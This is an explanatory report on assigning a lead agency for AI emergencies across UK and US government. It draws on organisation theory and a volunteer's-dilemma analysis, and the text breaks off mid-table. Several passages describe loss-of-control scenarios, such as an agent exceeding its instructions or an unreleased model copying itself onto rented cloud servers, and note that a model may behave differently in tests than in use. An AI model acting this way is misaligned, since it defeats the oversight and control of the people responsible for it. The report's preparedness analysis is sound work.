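# Who leads when an AI emergency crosses agencies: lead-agency ambiguity and interagency coordination

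## What a lead agency does and why an AI emergency blurs the choice

A lead agency is the body a government names to direct or coordinate its response to an emergency. The choice is usually easy for familiar hazards, because some ministry already deals with floods, animal disease or banks and continues to do so in an emergency. No single ministry has the same settled responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI emergency is a sudden, serious harm that an AI system causes or greatly worsens and that ordinary procedures cannot handle. It could affect computer networks, hospitals, banks and armed forces at once, each with its own ministry and laws. Most governments have not said which body would be in charge in that case.

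Any lead agency would depend on interagency coordination, the arrangements by which bodies with separate legal duties share information and agree on action.

### The work of a lead agency

Britain names a ministry in advance to lead on each type of emergency and calls it the lead government department. The *Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's handbook for managing crises from the centre, sets out the department's duties. It first assesses the situation by collecting reports, and shares a common picture of events with the rest of government. It writes a plan for the specific emergency, coordinates the other ministries and agencies, finds scientific advice, watches for knock-on effects in other sectors and keeps in touch with responders on the ground. It informs the public and the press, briefs ministers, accounts to Parliament and later gives evidence to any public inquiry. It also prepares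 the handover to recovery, which someone else may lead. For example, the environment ministry leads the response to a serious flood, and the local government ministry leads the recovery.

The United States has looser rules for naming a lead agency, but the agency's work is similar. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the president may designate a lead federal agency for an incident that has no formal disaster declaration, or the agencies involved may agree to recognise one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), the lead agency's senior official then sets objectives and priorities, finds gaps in the response, coordinates with states and companies, and acts as spokesperson.

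The spokesperson's job can move away from the lead agency as an emergency grows. Under the British Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model*, the lead department's communications director runs the messaging in a limited emergency. Once the emergency affects several departments, the prime minister's office sets the direction and the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, coordinates the rest. Most AI emergencies of the kind discussed here would affect several departments early.

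### Directing, coordinating and holding legal power

Directing means giving orders that others must follow, while coordinating means fitting together the work of bodies that keep their own chains of command. Under JESIP's *Definition of Terms Used*, the glossary of the British emergency services' joint doctrine, one service cannot command another, though a service's commander may give the lead service control of some staff for a specific task. A police officer leading the response to an explosion therefore cannot order a fire crew into the building.

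National governments work in much the same way. The British handbook has five levels of response. COBR, the committee system through which ministers and officials manage national crises, coordinates the ministries at the fourth level and directs them only at the fifth. In the United States, the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003) made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents but left every other agency's legal authority unchanged. Agencies must cooperate with the Secretary, but the Secretary cannot use a power that only a regulator holds, even if the regulator decides not to use it.

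A plan can put a body in charge without giving it the means to act. In an AI emergency this could become a problem within hours, since the first useful step may be to order a private company to withdraw a model, close a customer's account or hand over logs. Such an order needs a basis in statute. British ministers can make emergency regulations to fill a gap in the law, though these lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. The appendices to the *Amber Book* say the lead department should draft the regulations, working closely with the Cabinet Office, so a government that cannot agree on its lead department would also be unsure who should draft them.

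### Who could lead

Four kinds of body have a plausible claim.

A national security council is close to the head of government and can bring together military, intelligence and civilian officials, which suits an emergency that a foreign state may have caused. But its staff may have no power of command. HSPD-5, for example, expressly gives the president's assistants no authority to issue orders to departments.

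A central crisis secretariat, such as the COBR Unit in the Cabinet Office, keeps watch around the clock and can assemble ministries quickly whatever the hazard. It relies on those ministries for specialist knowledge and most legal powers.

An emergency management agency, such as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), has practised staff and working links with local responders. But the US disaster statute fits AI poorly, because it defines a "major disaster" as a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion. The president can declare an "emergency" more freely. President Trump has also suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form.

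AI bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have staff who test advanced models and deal with the companies that make them. But testing models takes different skills from running a crisis, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) noted that the institutes then saw companies' internal models only if the companies chose to show them.

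### Four shocks that point to different leads

The best agency to lead depends on the kind of emergency. Suppose criminals or a foreign intelligence service use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision) to break into an electricity network. There is an offender, so the police and the intelligence services have a claim to lead. The national cyber agency also has a claim, as does the energy ministry, which has to maintain the electricity supply.

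An emergency caused by a faulty foundation model, a large AI model that underlies products in many sectors, has no offender. A bad update could disrupt hospital triage, insurance claims and freight schedules in the same week. The regulator for each industry would see its own part of the damage. Only the developer could fix the model, and it may not answer to any of those regulators.

An AI agent acting beyond its instructions seems like a job for a body that specializes in AI, because the urgent questions are what the system can do and whether anyone can stop it. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would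 be responsible for it and what legal powers would be needed to shut it down. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

The remaining case is a market shock driven by AI. Trading systems that use similar models might all sell the same assets within minutes, or a convincing fake report might start a run on a bank. Finance ministries, central banks and market regulators would expect to lead. But in Britain the Treasury's lead role covers disruption to critical financial services, so it may not cover a collapse in prices while every exchange and payment system works normally.

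Expert planning has covered some of these cases more than others. Mengesha and colleagues sort their scenarios into loss of control, cyber threats, biological threats and concentration of power. Wasil and colleagues worked through loss of control, stolen models and biological weapons. Neither set has a category for a faulty shared model or a market shock, the two cases in which ordinary regulators would probably respond first. Advice based on these scenarios is therefore likely to favour security agencies.

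### When nobody yet knows the cause

The four shocks are easy to tell apart on paper but can look the same in practice. Suppose several banks' fraud checks start rejecting genuine customers while hospital booking systems assign patients to the wrong clinics, and all of these systems run on one company's model. An intruder may have tampered with the model, a routine update may have gone wrong, or an agent with access to customers' systems may have changed settings while pursuing its own task. Bank clerks and hospital receptionists would see the same errors in each case. To find the cause, investigators would need to get logs from the developer, the cloud provider and the customers, then compare versions of the model and search for signs of a break-in, which could easily take days.

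Private companies would also hold most of the evidence at first. Wasil and colleagues expected company employees to be among the first to notice danger, and warned that an official who heard of it might not know whom to tell. Somani and colleagues point out that detection rests largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

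Agencies have long had to respond to disasters whose cause was unclear. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people, the National Transportation Safety Board led the investigation and worked closely with the FBI, because the explosion might have been terrorism. The cause turned out to be fuel vapour in a tank. The two agencies could work side by side because the explosion was over. An AI emergency may still be spreading, and the right first move depends on its cause. Responders would need to restore the earlier version if an update failed, preserve evidence and shut out the intruder if there was an attack, or cut off access and search for copies if an agent had escaped.

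A plan that assigns the lead by cause cannot be applied until the cause is known. For example, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the UK government's list of lead departments, gives the defence ministry a share of the lead for disrupted satellite services only if the disruption is malicious. Assigning the lead by consequence, according to which sector is affected, does not require knowing the cause, but it produces several leads when several sectors are affected at once.

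The other solution is to have a temporary lead while investigators are still working. Where the right department is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on the choice and coordinates until there is a decision, leading where necessary. Under HSPD-5, the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates once more than one federal agency is substantially involved. The National Response Team, the American interagency group for oil and chemical spills, has recommended that the Department of Homeland Security also have procedures to identify and announce the lead quickly whenever there is doubt.

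The same difficulty applies to the advice of Mengesha and colleagues, who want governments to name a lead institution in advance for each class of AI crisis. That would work well when the class is clear from the start, for instance when a developer reports that a model has escaped. It helps less in the Monday morning scenario described above. Their pilot study gives another reason for caution, because the essential government capabilities differed about as much between scenarios of the same class as between classes. The team treats this result as tentative, having rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

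### Three ways the response can fail

A jurisdiction gap is a harm or task that no body has the duty or power to deal with. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, gives an American example. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents (New York's applies from January 2027), "but reporting is not response", and no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. An office could receive a report and have no duty to act on it.

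Duplicated response means that two or more bodies do the same task, or give conflicting orders, without agreement. It doesn't include planned overlap, such as two laboratories agreeing to examine the same model as a sensible precaution. In a duplicated response, a cyber agency might tell hospitals to disconnect a model immediately while the health regulator tells them to keep it running until they have a safe substitute. Eight days after the TWA crash, the safety board became the only agency authorised to speak with victims' families, replacing separate city, state and federal press conferences.

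A response can stall when each agency waits for another to act or for someone to settle who leads, as happened after the anthrax letters of 2001. For the first couple of days after a contaminated letter reached the Senate, the US Capitol Police managed the crisis there without an incident command structure. The force's board then took the unusual step of hiring an outside consultant as incident commander. A 2002 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that early confusion about who was in charge had tended to slow the response. A federal plan for such events existed, but responders were generally unaware of how it could help them.

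### The evidence on who would lead

That episode shows that written plans and laws, which set out who is supposed to lead, are not enough to establish who actually would. Checklists drawn from them have the same limit. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades capacity to respond to AI incidents by signs such as an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises since 2024 and published reviews afterwards. These are sensible things to look for, but a country can have all of them and still respond badly.

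Five other kinds of evidence are useful but limited. Organisation theory explains why central command or looser networks tend to work under given conditions, though researchers developed most of it by studying hazards unrelated to AI. Histories of past crises record what officials did under real pressure, but it is unclear how far an oil spill or an epidemic resembles a failing model. Exercises can put an AI scenario in front of the people who would have to handle it, but the organisers choose the scenario and the players know that nobody will be hurt. The AI incidents of 2026 are the nearest thing to direct observation, but there are too few to cover all four shocks. Expert proposals are useful mainly for the gaps they identify, since the merits of a proposal are debatable until a government adopts it and has to use it.

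## Theory: central command, networks and the problem of many responders

Scholars of organisation have long disagreed about whether an emergency needs one commander or a network of cooperating bodies. The answer depends on how fast the harm spreads and who can understand it, and in an AI emergency these two factors could favour opposite approaches.

### One commander and one plan

The Incident Command System (ICS) is the standard American method of running an emergency response under a single commander. California fire services and their state and federal partners developed it in the 1970s, after wildfires killed 16 people in the autumn of 1970. The agencies fighting those fires had no common vocabulary, radio system or chain of command. The incident commander sets the objectives, and section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Every responder reports to one supervisor,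 who should have between three and seven subordinates. The planning staff write a plan for each period of work, often 12 or 24 hours, and one information officer deals with the press. The 2003 White House directive on domestic incidents made adopting ICS a condition of federal preparedness grants, which spread the method across the country.

Central command works best when delay is harmful and orders might conflict. If two agencies disagree about whether hospitals should disconnect a model, a commander can settle the matter in minutes and announce the decision once, whereas the agencies might take all day to negotiate as equals.

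ICS also covers incidents in which several bodies have legal authority. In a "unified command", their senior officials agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and each body keeps its own powers. This helps less than the name suggests because it still depends on the officials reaching agreement.

An AI emergency would also strain the method because the engineers who could repair a faulty model work for its developer and may never have heard of ICS. At a fire, the commander directs crews that other agencies have sent to help and that have trained in the same system.

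### The case for networks

The sociologist Russell Dynes made an influential case against command and control in *Community Emergency Planning* (1994). He traced emergency planning to military analogies, which led planners to treat every emergency as a version of an enemy attack, expect social chaos and prescribe command and control. Research on how people behave in emergencies, he argued, does not support that picture. He proposed that planners instead assume continuity, coordination and cooperation. On this view, people mostly carry on with their usual roles and solve problems together, and a plan should help them do so. He also warned that new laws and technology often make emergency plans more rigid.

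His argument partly applies to AI. When a booking system starts sending patients to the wrong clinics, the receptionists know which appointments cannot wait and whether the old paper forms are still in the cupboard. No national commander knows that about every hospital. But improvisation can do harm when people cannot see the cause. People usually keep away from a flooded river because they can see it. In an AI emergency, a hospital might unknowingly switch to another product that runs on the same faulty model, or a bank might restart a system that an intruder still controls.

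Networks can also be slow. The public administration scholar Jalonen points out that collaborative governance tends to favour consensus decisions, which can delay the sharing and use of information in a crisis.

Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) suggests that central command and networks differ less in practice than in theory. He studied several American emergencies, including Hurricane Katrina, in which responders used ICS. The responders were formally organised as a hierarchy but still behaved like members of a network. Agencies shared authority and sometimes contested it, coordination became harder as more of them joined, and commanders relied on trust where they lacked formal powers. If Moynihan is right, an appointed commander will still depend on good relations between agencies.

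### Three ways to govern a network

If even a command system is partly a network, a government has to decide how to run the network. In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis define a network as three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own, and they describe three ways to govern one. Under shared governance, the members decide everything together. Under a lead organisation, one member takes the main decisions and coordinates the rest. Under a network administrative organisation, a separate body exists only to run the network. Britain's lead government department resembles a lead organisation, while the COBR Unit in the Cabinet Office is closer to a network administrative organisation.

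No form is best everywhere. Provan and Kenis expect each to work under different conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for joint skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Administrative organisation | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

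"Joint skills" here means the skills of coordinating the whole network, which matter more when each member's work depends on the others'. Size matters because the number of relationships grows faster than the number of members. Six bodies form 15 pairs, and 20 form 190. Provan and Kenis think shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, though a high-trust network can manage more.

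An AI emergency that hit hospitals, banks and the electricity grid would probably exceed that number on the first day, once the regulators, the police, the cyber agency, the developer and its cloud provider had joined, so shared governance looks like a poor choice. The other conditions are harder to reconcile. A medical regulator and an intelligence service have little history of working together and may disagree about whether to restore a service or preserve evidence, which favours a lead organisation. But there are many bodies and their tasks depend on one another, which favours an administrative organisation. A possible compromise is a standing secretariat that convenes everyone, with one ministry taking the decisions. Provan and Kenis see lead organisations as useful in the short run, when members cannot settle their own conflicts, even if the arrangement may not last.

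These are propositions, however, and Provan and Kenis drew many of their examples from health services, social care and business. Research on crises has done little to test such ideas against results. *Managing Crises Collaboratively* (Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 74 journal articles published between 1990 and April 2016. At most 16 dealt mainly with outcomes, compared with 39 on the process of collaboration. About half did not address any particular type of hazard. So theory can give a government reasons to prefer one form, but it cannot show that countries using that form have suffered less harm.

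### Crises that cross boundaries

Most of the cases behind this debate happened in a particular place, such as a burning hillside or a flooded town. In *Managing transboundary crises*, Ansell, Boin and Keller (2010) examined emergencies that spread across borders and sectors, including pandemics, cyber attacks and long failures of critical infrastructure. They asked what administrative machinery such crises require, and Nohrstedt and colleagues summarise their answer as four mechanisms.

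Distributed sense-making means combining different organizations' conflicting accounts of the problem. If banks and hospitals reported separate faults, somebody would have to notice that both used the same model. Networked coordination means designing institutions so that organizations can cooperate. Surge capacity is the ability to bring in extra people and supplies quickly, which in an AI emergency would include engineers who can examine a large model. Formal scaling procedures specify who makes decisions as a crisis grows.

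Naming a lead agency directly addresses the last of these and should help with coordination. But it doesn't add engineers, so a government could settle who leads and still lack the people to find the fault.

*Building European Union capacity to manage transboundary crises* compares networks and lead agencies on sense-making, coordination and legitimacy. Legitimacy affects whether people obey, though it gets little attention in arguments about speed. A hospital might follow an instruction from its health ministry but consult its lawyers if the same instruction came from an intelligence service.

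### Does an AI failure call for central control?

The sociologist Charles Perrow described a deeper conflict in *Normal Accidents* (1984), his study of failures in nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous systems. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack and few substitutes, so a fault spreads before anyone can discuss it. Perrow argued that such systems need central control, with operators carrying out prepared orders immediately. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see, so the people closest to the fault need local discretion to investigate and improvise. A nuclear reactor is both tightly coupled and complex. Perrow thought no organisation could be centralised and decentralised enough at the same time, and concluded that society should abandon nuclear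 power.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini gave a more hopeful account in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They found that crews on US Navy aircraft carriers followed the formal hierarchy in routine periods but deferred to whoever had the relevant skill when flight operations became intense. Those crews trained together constantly, an advantage that regulators and a software company meeting for the first time over a failed model would not have.

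A foundation model that customers reach through its developer's servers seems to have both of Perrow's properties. One update can change the behaviour of thousands of products at once, which is tight coupling. The products may then fail in ways that look unrelated, which is complexity. But coupling varies between users. A clinic that can go back to paper has some slack, while a bank that approves card payments in a fraction of a second has very little. Coupling is also looser if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because customers can run their own copies. A bad update would then spread more slowly, but no central order to the developer could withdraw the model everywhere.

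A market crash driven by similar trading systems is a clear case for central control. Exchanges already use automatic trading halts, which are central decisions made in advance. An AI agent acting beyond its instructions is harder to classify, because somebody has to cut off its access quickly, but only the staff who run each affected system may be able to tell its actions from normal traffic.

Governments could ease Perrow's dilemma by dividing up the decisions. One central body would decide about the shared component, for example whether the developer should restore last week's version, and each hospital or bank would decide how to cope in the meantime. The decisions wouldn't be fully separate, because withdrawing a model might harm patients in hospitals that have no substitute. The central body would therefore need to hear from the hospitals before giving the order. A useful plan would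 specify in advance who collects that information and how long the central body should wait for it.

### When more responders make a response safer

Whichever structure a government chooses, it may count on at least one agency acting because so many are involved, and simple arithmetic appears to support this.

Suppose *n* bodies could each carry out an urgent task, such as ordering a developer to suspend a model, and each does so with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each body fails to act with probability 1 − *p*, so they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five bodies and *p* = 0.8, that is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. A task that one body would neglect one time in five goes undone about once in 3,000 emergencies. The figures here and below are illustrative, because nobody has measured such probabilities for an AI emergency.

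In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau used this kind of reasoning to defend government overlap against reformers who considered it wasteful for two agencies to do similar work. He argued that engineers duplicate parts deliberately, because a system with spare parts can be far more reliable than any one of its parts. If an administration has no overlap, the failure of one part is enough to make the whole fail.

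Landau's argument requires the parts to fail independently, and agencies in an AI emergency might not. All five could be waiting for logs from the same developer. If no agency can act without the logs, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they do not arrive, the chance that nobody acts rises from 0.00032 to just over 0.05. Adding a sixth or seventh agency would hardly reduce it.

### When each body can leave it to another

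A second problem arises even if every agency has all the information it needs. An official who knows that four other agencies could act may leave it to one of them. John Darley and Bibb Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. In their 1968 experiment, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening.

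The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled the problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of *n* bodies chooses whether to act. If at least one acts, they each receive a benefit *b*. Each body that acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If none acts, none receives anything. An agency's loss might be a lawsuit from the developer, or blame if losing the model harms hospitals.

A body that acts is certain to receive *b* − *c*. A body that waits for others to act receives *b* unless all the others wait too. If each body waits with probability *q*, the other *n* − 1 bodies all wait with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average.

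Suppose the bodies are alike and have no agreement about who should go first. In equilibrium, meaning that no body could do better by changing its own behaviour, acting and waiting must be worth the same. If acting were worth more, every body would act, and then each would do better by waiting. If waiting were worth more, nobody would act, and then each would do better by acting. So:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1))

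*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The last line is Diekmann's (1993) formula in different notation. The probability that all *n* bodies leave the task undone is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows, with the earlier calculation alongside.

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts if each always has a 0.8 chance of acting |
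|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.00032 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.0000001 |

Both calculations give the same chance of inaction with two bodies, but with five the chance is about 400 times higher in Diekmann's game. The gap arises because the first calculation holds each body's chance of acting at 0.8 however many others there are, while in the game that chance falls as the number of bodies grows. Statistical independence does not explain the gap, since the bodies decide separately in both cases.

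Later work has tested how far the result depends on the details. Ted Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012) found that inaction still becomes more likely with more players when only one of the volunteers has to do the job. Weesie's *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994) considered players who can watch one another and must choose how long to wait in the hope that someone else goes first, much as agencies do in a stalled response. According to *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), when volunteers share the burden, extra players may make action more likely if that burden is low enough and falls steeply with each volunteer. Several regulators might achieve this by signing one joint order, so that no single one takes all the blame.

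The game fits thankless tasks better than attractive ones. Agencies often want to hold the press conference, because it brings attention and perhaps a larger budget. When acting is rewarding, several agencies will act at once and duplicate the response. The same emergency could easily produce both duplication and inaction, with three agencies briefing journalists and none ordering the model's suspension.

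### What naming a lead changes

Diekmann's game also has *n* other equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, in which only that body acts and the others rely on it. Diekmann notes that players usually cannot reach these equilibria without coordination. Naming a lead agency provides that coordination. The lead knows that nobody else will step in, so it acts, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 0.13 to zero. The lead does no worse than it would have done on average without the appointment, and every other body does better. These results are the same whichever body the government names, so they give no reason to prefer a cyber agency to a health ministry.

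A fall to zero is unrealistic because it assumes that a body which tries to act always succeeds. If each attempt works only 80 per cent of the time, and the four other bodies stand down completely, a single lead leaves the task undone with probability 0.2. That is slightly worse than naming no lead, where five bodies playing the same game would leave it undone with probability about 0.18.

If a second body acting as deputy steps in when the lead fails, and its own attempts also succeed 80 per cent of the time, the chance of failure drops to 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. This works only if the deputy can see in time that the lead has failed and has the legal power to take over.

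Landau's defence of overlap is therefore compatible with having one lead, provided the overlap is in the right place. Disaster researchers have long made a similar distinction. In a 1991 definition quoted by Nohrstedt and colleagues, coordination aims to remove "unnecessary (as opposed to strategic) duplication of services". Several agencies watching for early signs of trouble are more likely to spot them than one agency, but a second agency giving its own orders to hospitals can undo the work of the first. The deputy should also have its own route to the evidence, such as logs from the cloud provider, so that it does not get stuck for the same reason as the lead.

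## Written plans: the United Kingdom's lead department system

Britain already has something close to a named lead with a deputy, because the Cabinet Office can step in if a lead government department struggles or if it is unclear which department should lead. But the government has not published a lead department for AI emergencies, and in July 2026 it abolished the department that would have been the natural choice.

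### How the Cabinet Office names a lead

The Cabinet Office decides which department leads on each risk. It usually picks the one that already makes policy on the subject, because that department's officials know the sector and the companies in it. Under the UK government's list of lead departments, the lead department must also assess the risk, try to prevent it, and write and rehearse plans, starting well before an emergency.

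The lead department can change during an emergency, most often when recovery begins, as with floods. After a major fire in an English building, the Home Office hands the lead to the local government ministry. After most terrorist attacks in England, the Home Office supports the victims, but the government chooses the other recovery leads only once it knows what the damage is. The lead can also depend on how an emergency develops. The environment ministry leads the response to poor air quality, unless the work falls mainly on the health service, when the health ministry leads. An entry for AI might need a similar clause, because a computing fault could disrupt hospitals within hours.

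When no department is the clear choice, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister and coordinates in the meantime. The UK government's *Amber Book* gives the example of a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder. The Cabinet Office also looks for another department if a body's regulatory duties stop it from doing everything a lead should do.

The government expects cases with an unclear lead to be rare, and the rule for them has no deadline. The lack of a deadline hardly matters in a drought, but in an AI emergency ministers might have only a few hours at the start to decide whether to suspend a model, and the Cabinet Office could easily still be the temporary lead at that point.

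A lead department runs the response until the emergency becomes more than it can handle, and the Cabinet Office then advises the Prime Minister's office on whether to convene COBR. The handbook's rough thresholds for this step include effects across the whole country, knock-on damage in several sectors, an event unlike anything in the plans, and more work than the lead department can coordinate. The failure of a model that banks and hospitals both use would probably meet all of these on the first day. In a whole-system emergency, which affects most parts of government and society at once, the Cabinet Office takes on a leadership role.

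### Following an AI failure through the list

The published list has 46 types of emergency, from drought to disruption of the armed forces, and none is for AI. The government left out a few risks on national security grounds, so an unpublished entry for AI may exist.

An AI failure would still have leads, because the last 13 entries cover disruption to critical sectors whatever the cause, and their heading expressly includes cyber attacks and "major software failure". But each lead would have a good claim only to its own part of the emergency. In the earlier example, banks' fraud checks reject genuine customers while hospital booking systems send patients to the wrong clinics. The Treasury leads on disruption of financial services. The Department of Health and Social Care leads on hospitals in England, but health is devolved, so the Scottish and Welsh governments and the Northern Ireland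 Executive lead on theirs. One faulty model would therefore have four health leads. If a phone company also used the model to route calls, the lead would be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which no longer exists. If the armed forces used it to order spare parts, the Ministry of Defence would lead on that.

When a failure spreads, the list's rule is that the department responsible for the disrupted sector leads, while other departments handle the knock-on effects in their own sectors. In a power cut, the energy ministry restores power and the health ministry looks after the hospitals. But a faulty foundation model has no obvious lead department. Its developer is not a bank, a hospital or a phone company, and the list has no entry for AI or cloud services, although a generous reading of "telecommunication services" might cover some data centres. The Treasury and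 the health ministry would both be handling knock-on effects, and the Cabinet Office would have to find someone to deal with the model itself.

An escaped model fits these entries even less well. Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers but has not yet disrupted anything. The government could respond, because the legal definition of an emergency includes events that may cause serious damage. But the entries depend on which sector has stopped working, and none has, which leaves the clearest jurisdiction gap in the published British plans.

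### An old list and missing guidance

The list dates from August 2023. It was still in place on 26 November 2026, according to the update log of its web page, the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011). DSIT is the listed lead for both telecommunications and space-based services.

Some of the other names are also out of date. The local government ministry is listed under its old title, but this does little harm because everyone knows where its staff went. DSIT's staff and duties went to several places. Telecoms policy moved to the culture department, which has presumably inherited the telecoms entry. Responsibility for satellites is less clear. It may have gone to the business department along with science, but duty officers should not have to guess which department leads.

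On the same day in November, the Cabinet Office removed *The Lead Government Department and its role*, its guidance on what a lead department should do. The log doesn't include a reason. The most likely explanation is that a replacement was coming, in which case officials removed the old guidance before publishing the new version. The UK Government had promised new expectations for lead departments by the end of 2025. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) gave the date as autumn 2026, and the UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) gave it as October to December.

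Departments can still use the *Amber Book*, which lists a lead's duties during a response. The missing guidance matters most to a ministry new to the lead role, such as a culture department that took over responsibility for the telephone network four months earlier.

### The Covid Inquiry's case against the model

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, under Baroness Hallett, recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies. The Inquiry considered the model "not appropriate" for such emergencies (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The health ministry was in charge early in the pandemic, which soon closed schools and emptied offices as well as filling hospitals.

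The Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to lead the preparations for such emergencies instead. The Cabinet Office would check whether other departments were ready, help them correct problems, and take unresolved ones to a committee of senior ministers. A single ministry is badly placed to do this because it has no authority to inspect the plans of its equals. A ministry for AI would have the same problem if it tried to find out whether the Treasury had prepared for the failure of a model used by every large bank.

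In its reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed to give the Cabinet Office a larger role but refused to abolish the lead department model. Ministers argued that the department that handles a subject every day understands it best and has the working relationships and the means to act. They added that no organisation could manage these risks alone. To make the best use of limited resources, they confined the Cabinet Office's larger role to risks whose impact is rated "catastrophic" in the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country.

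People who had run parts of the system mostly took the government's side. The National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records a House of Lords hearing that July with three of them. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, pointed out that departments hold the statutory powers, so the centre has to work through them unless Parliament moves those powers. He also feared that a country with one central crisis body could handle only one crisis at a time. He could get departments to cooperate by calling a meeting they had to attend, talking to the Treasury about their money, or having the Prime Minister reprimand their minister.

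Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, was more critical. She had seen departments agree a position in the Cabinet Office and the lead minister then do something else when it was time to act. She had designed the National Security Council partly to prevent this. She still saw no better system, because the money belongs to the secretary of state who has to account for it. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, complained that departments tend to ignore the knock-on effects of another department's risks. He thought the model could work if the Cabinet Office tested departments' plans and led in a catastrophe.

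All three had worked inside the system, and de Minckwitz declared that his current employer sells risk software to government. An internal review that the government at first kept secret was more critical. It concluded that the lead department model needed a refresh and called for a permanent crisis team in the Cabinet Office, according to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*.

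McGuinness's argument about powers is persuasive for floods and banks, where the same department has both the experts and the legal powers. It is weaker for a shared AI model, because the government's experts on such models work at AISI, which is not a regulator, while the legal powers belong to departments and regulators that may never have examined one.

### What has changed since the refusal

The government has since moved partway towards the Inquiry's position but kept the lead department model. In 2025 it merged its long-term resilience staff with the COBR Unit to form a COBR Directorate. Officials have also written a plan for each catastrophic risk that sets out what triggers central involvement and who takes which decisions. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office piloted independent panels to check the government's preparations for whole-system risks, which partly answers the complaint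 that departments assess themselves.

The UK Government's (2026) reply to the Inquiry's second report adds a step for long emergencies. COBR would manage the first phase of a pandemic, and the government would then consider handing over to a Cabinet Office taskforce. A senior official chosen by the Cabinet Secretary would lead the taskforce, while one committee of ministers would handle strategy and another operations. The health ministry would remain the lead department, but most of the big decisions would be made outside it.

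Whether AI would get the same treatment depends partly on the government's classified risk assessment. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public version of that assessment, would include loss of control. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not promise that it would. He replied that the existing register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, the government's term for a medium- or long-term challenge, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at DSIT. Classing AI as a chronic risk may be reasonable for a gradual loss of jobs or trust, but it is odd for the escape of a model, which could happen in an afternoon.

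The new edition, published in July 2026, includes a scenario for a mass computer outage like the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. In that failure, a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world, so the scenario is a fair stand-in for a bad update to a foundation model. Every risk in the classified assessment has a lead department, so this one must too, but the public list is three years older than the scenario and can't be used to identify that department.

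The classified assessment may also rate some AI risk as catastrophic. If it doesn't, the Prime Minister could still order a centrally led response, as the Prime Minister can for any risk, but officials would have to start without a plan written for that purpose.

### Who owns AI policy since July 2026

DSIT used to cover AI policy, AISI, telecoms, online safety and science. On 22 July 2026, Andy Burnham's government announced that it would divide these responsibilities among several bodies. The table lists the main recipients from the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The last column is an inference about what each body might do in an AI emergency.

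| Department | What it gained | Likely part in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI use in the civil service, AISI | Convene ministries, examine the model |
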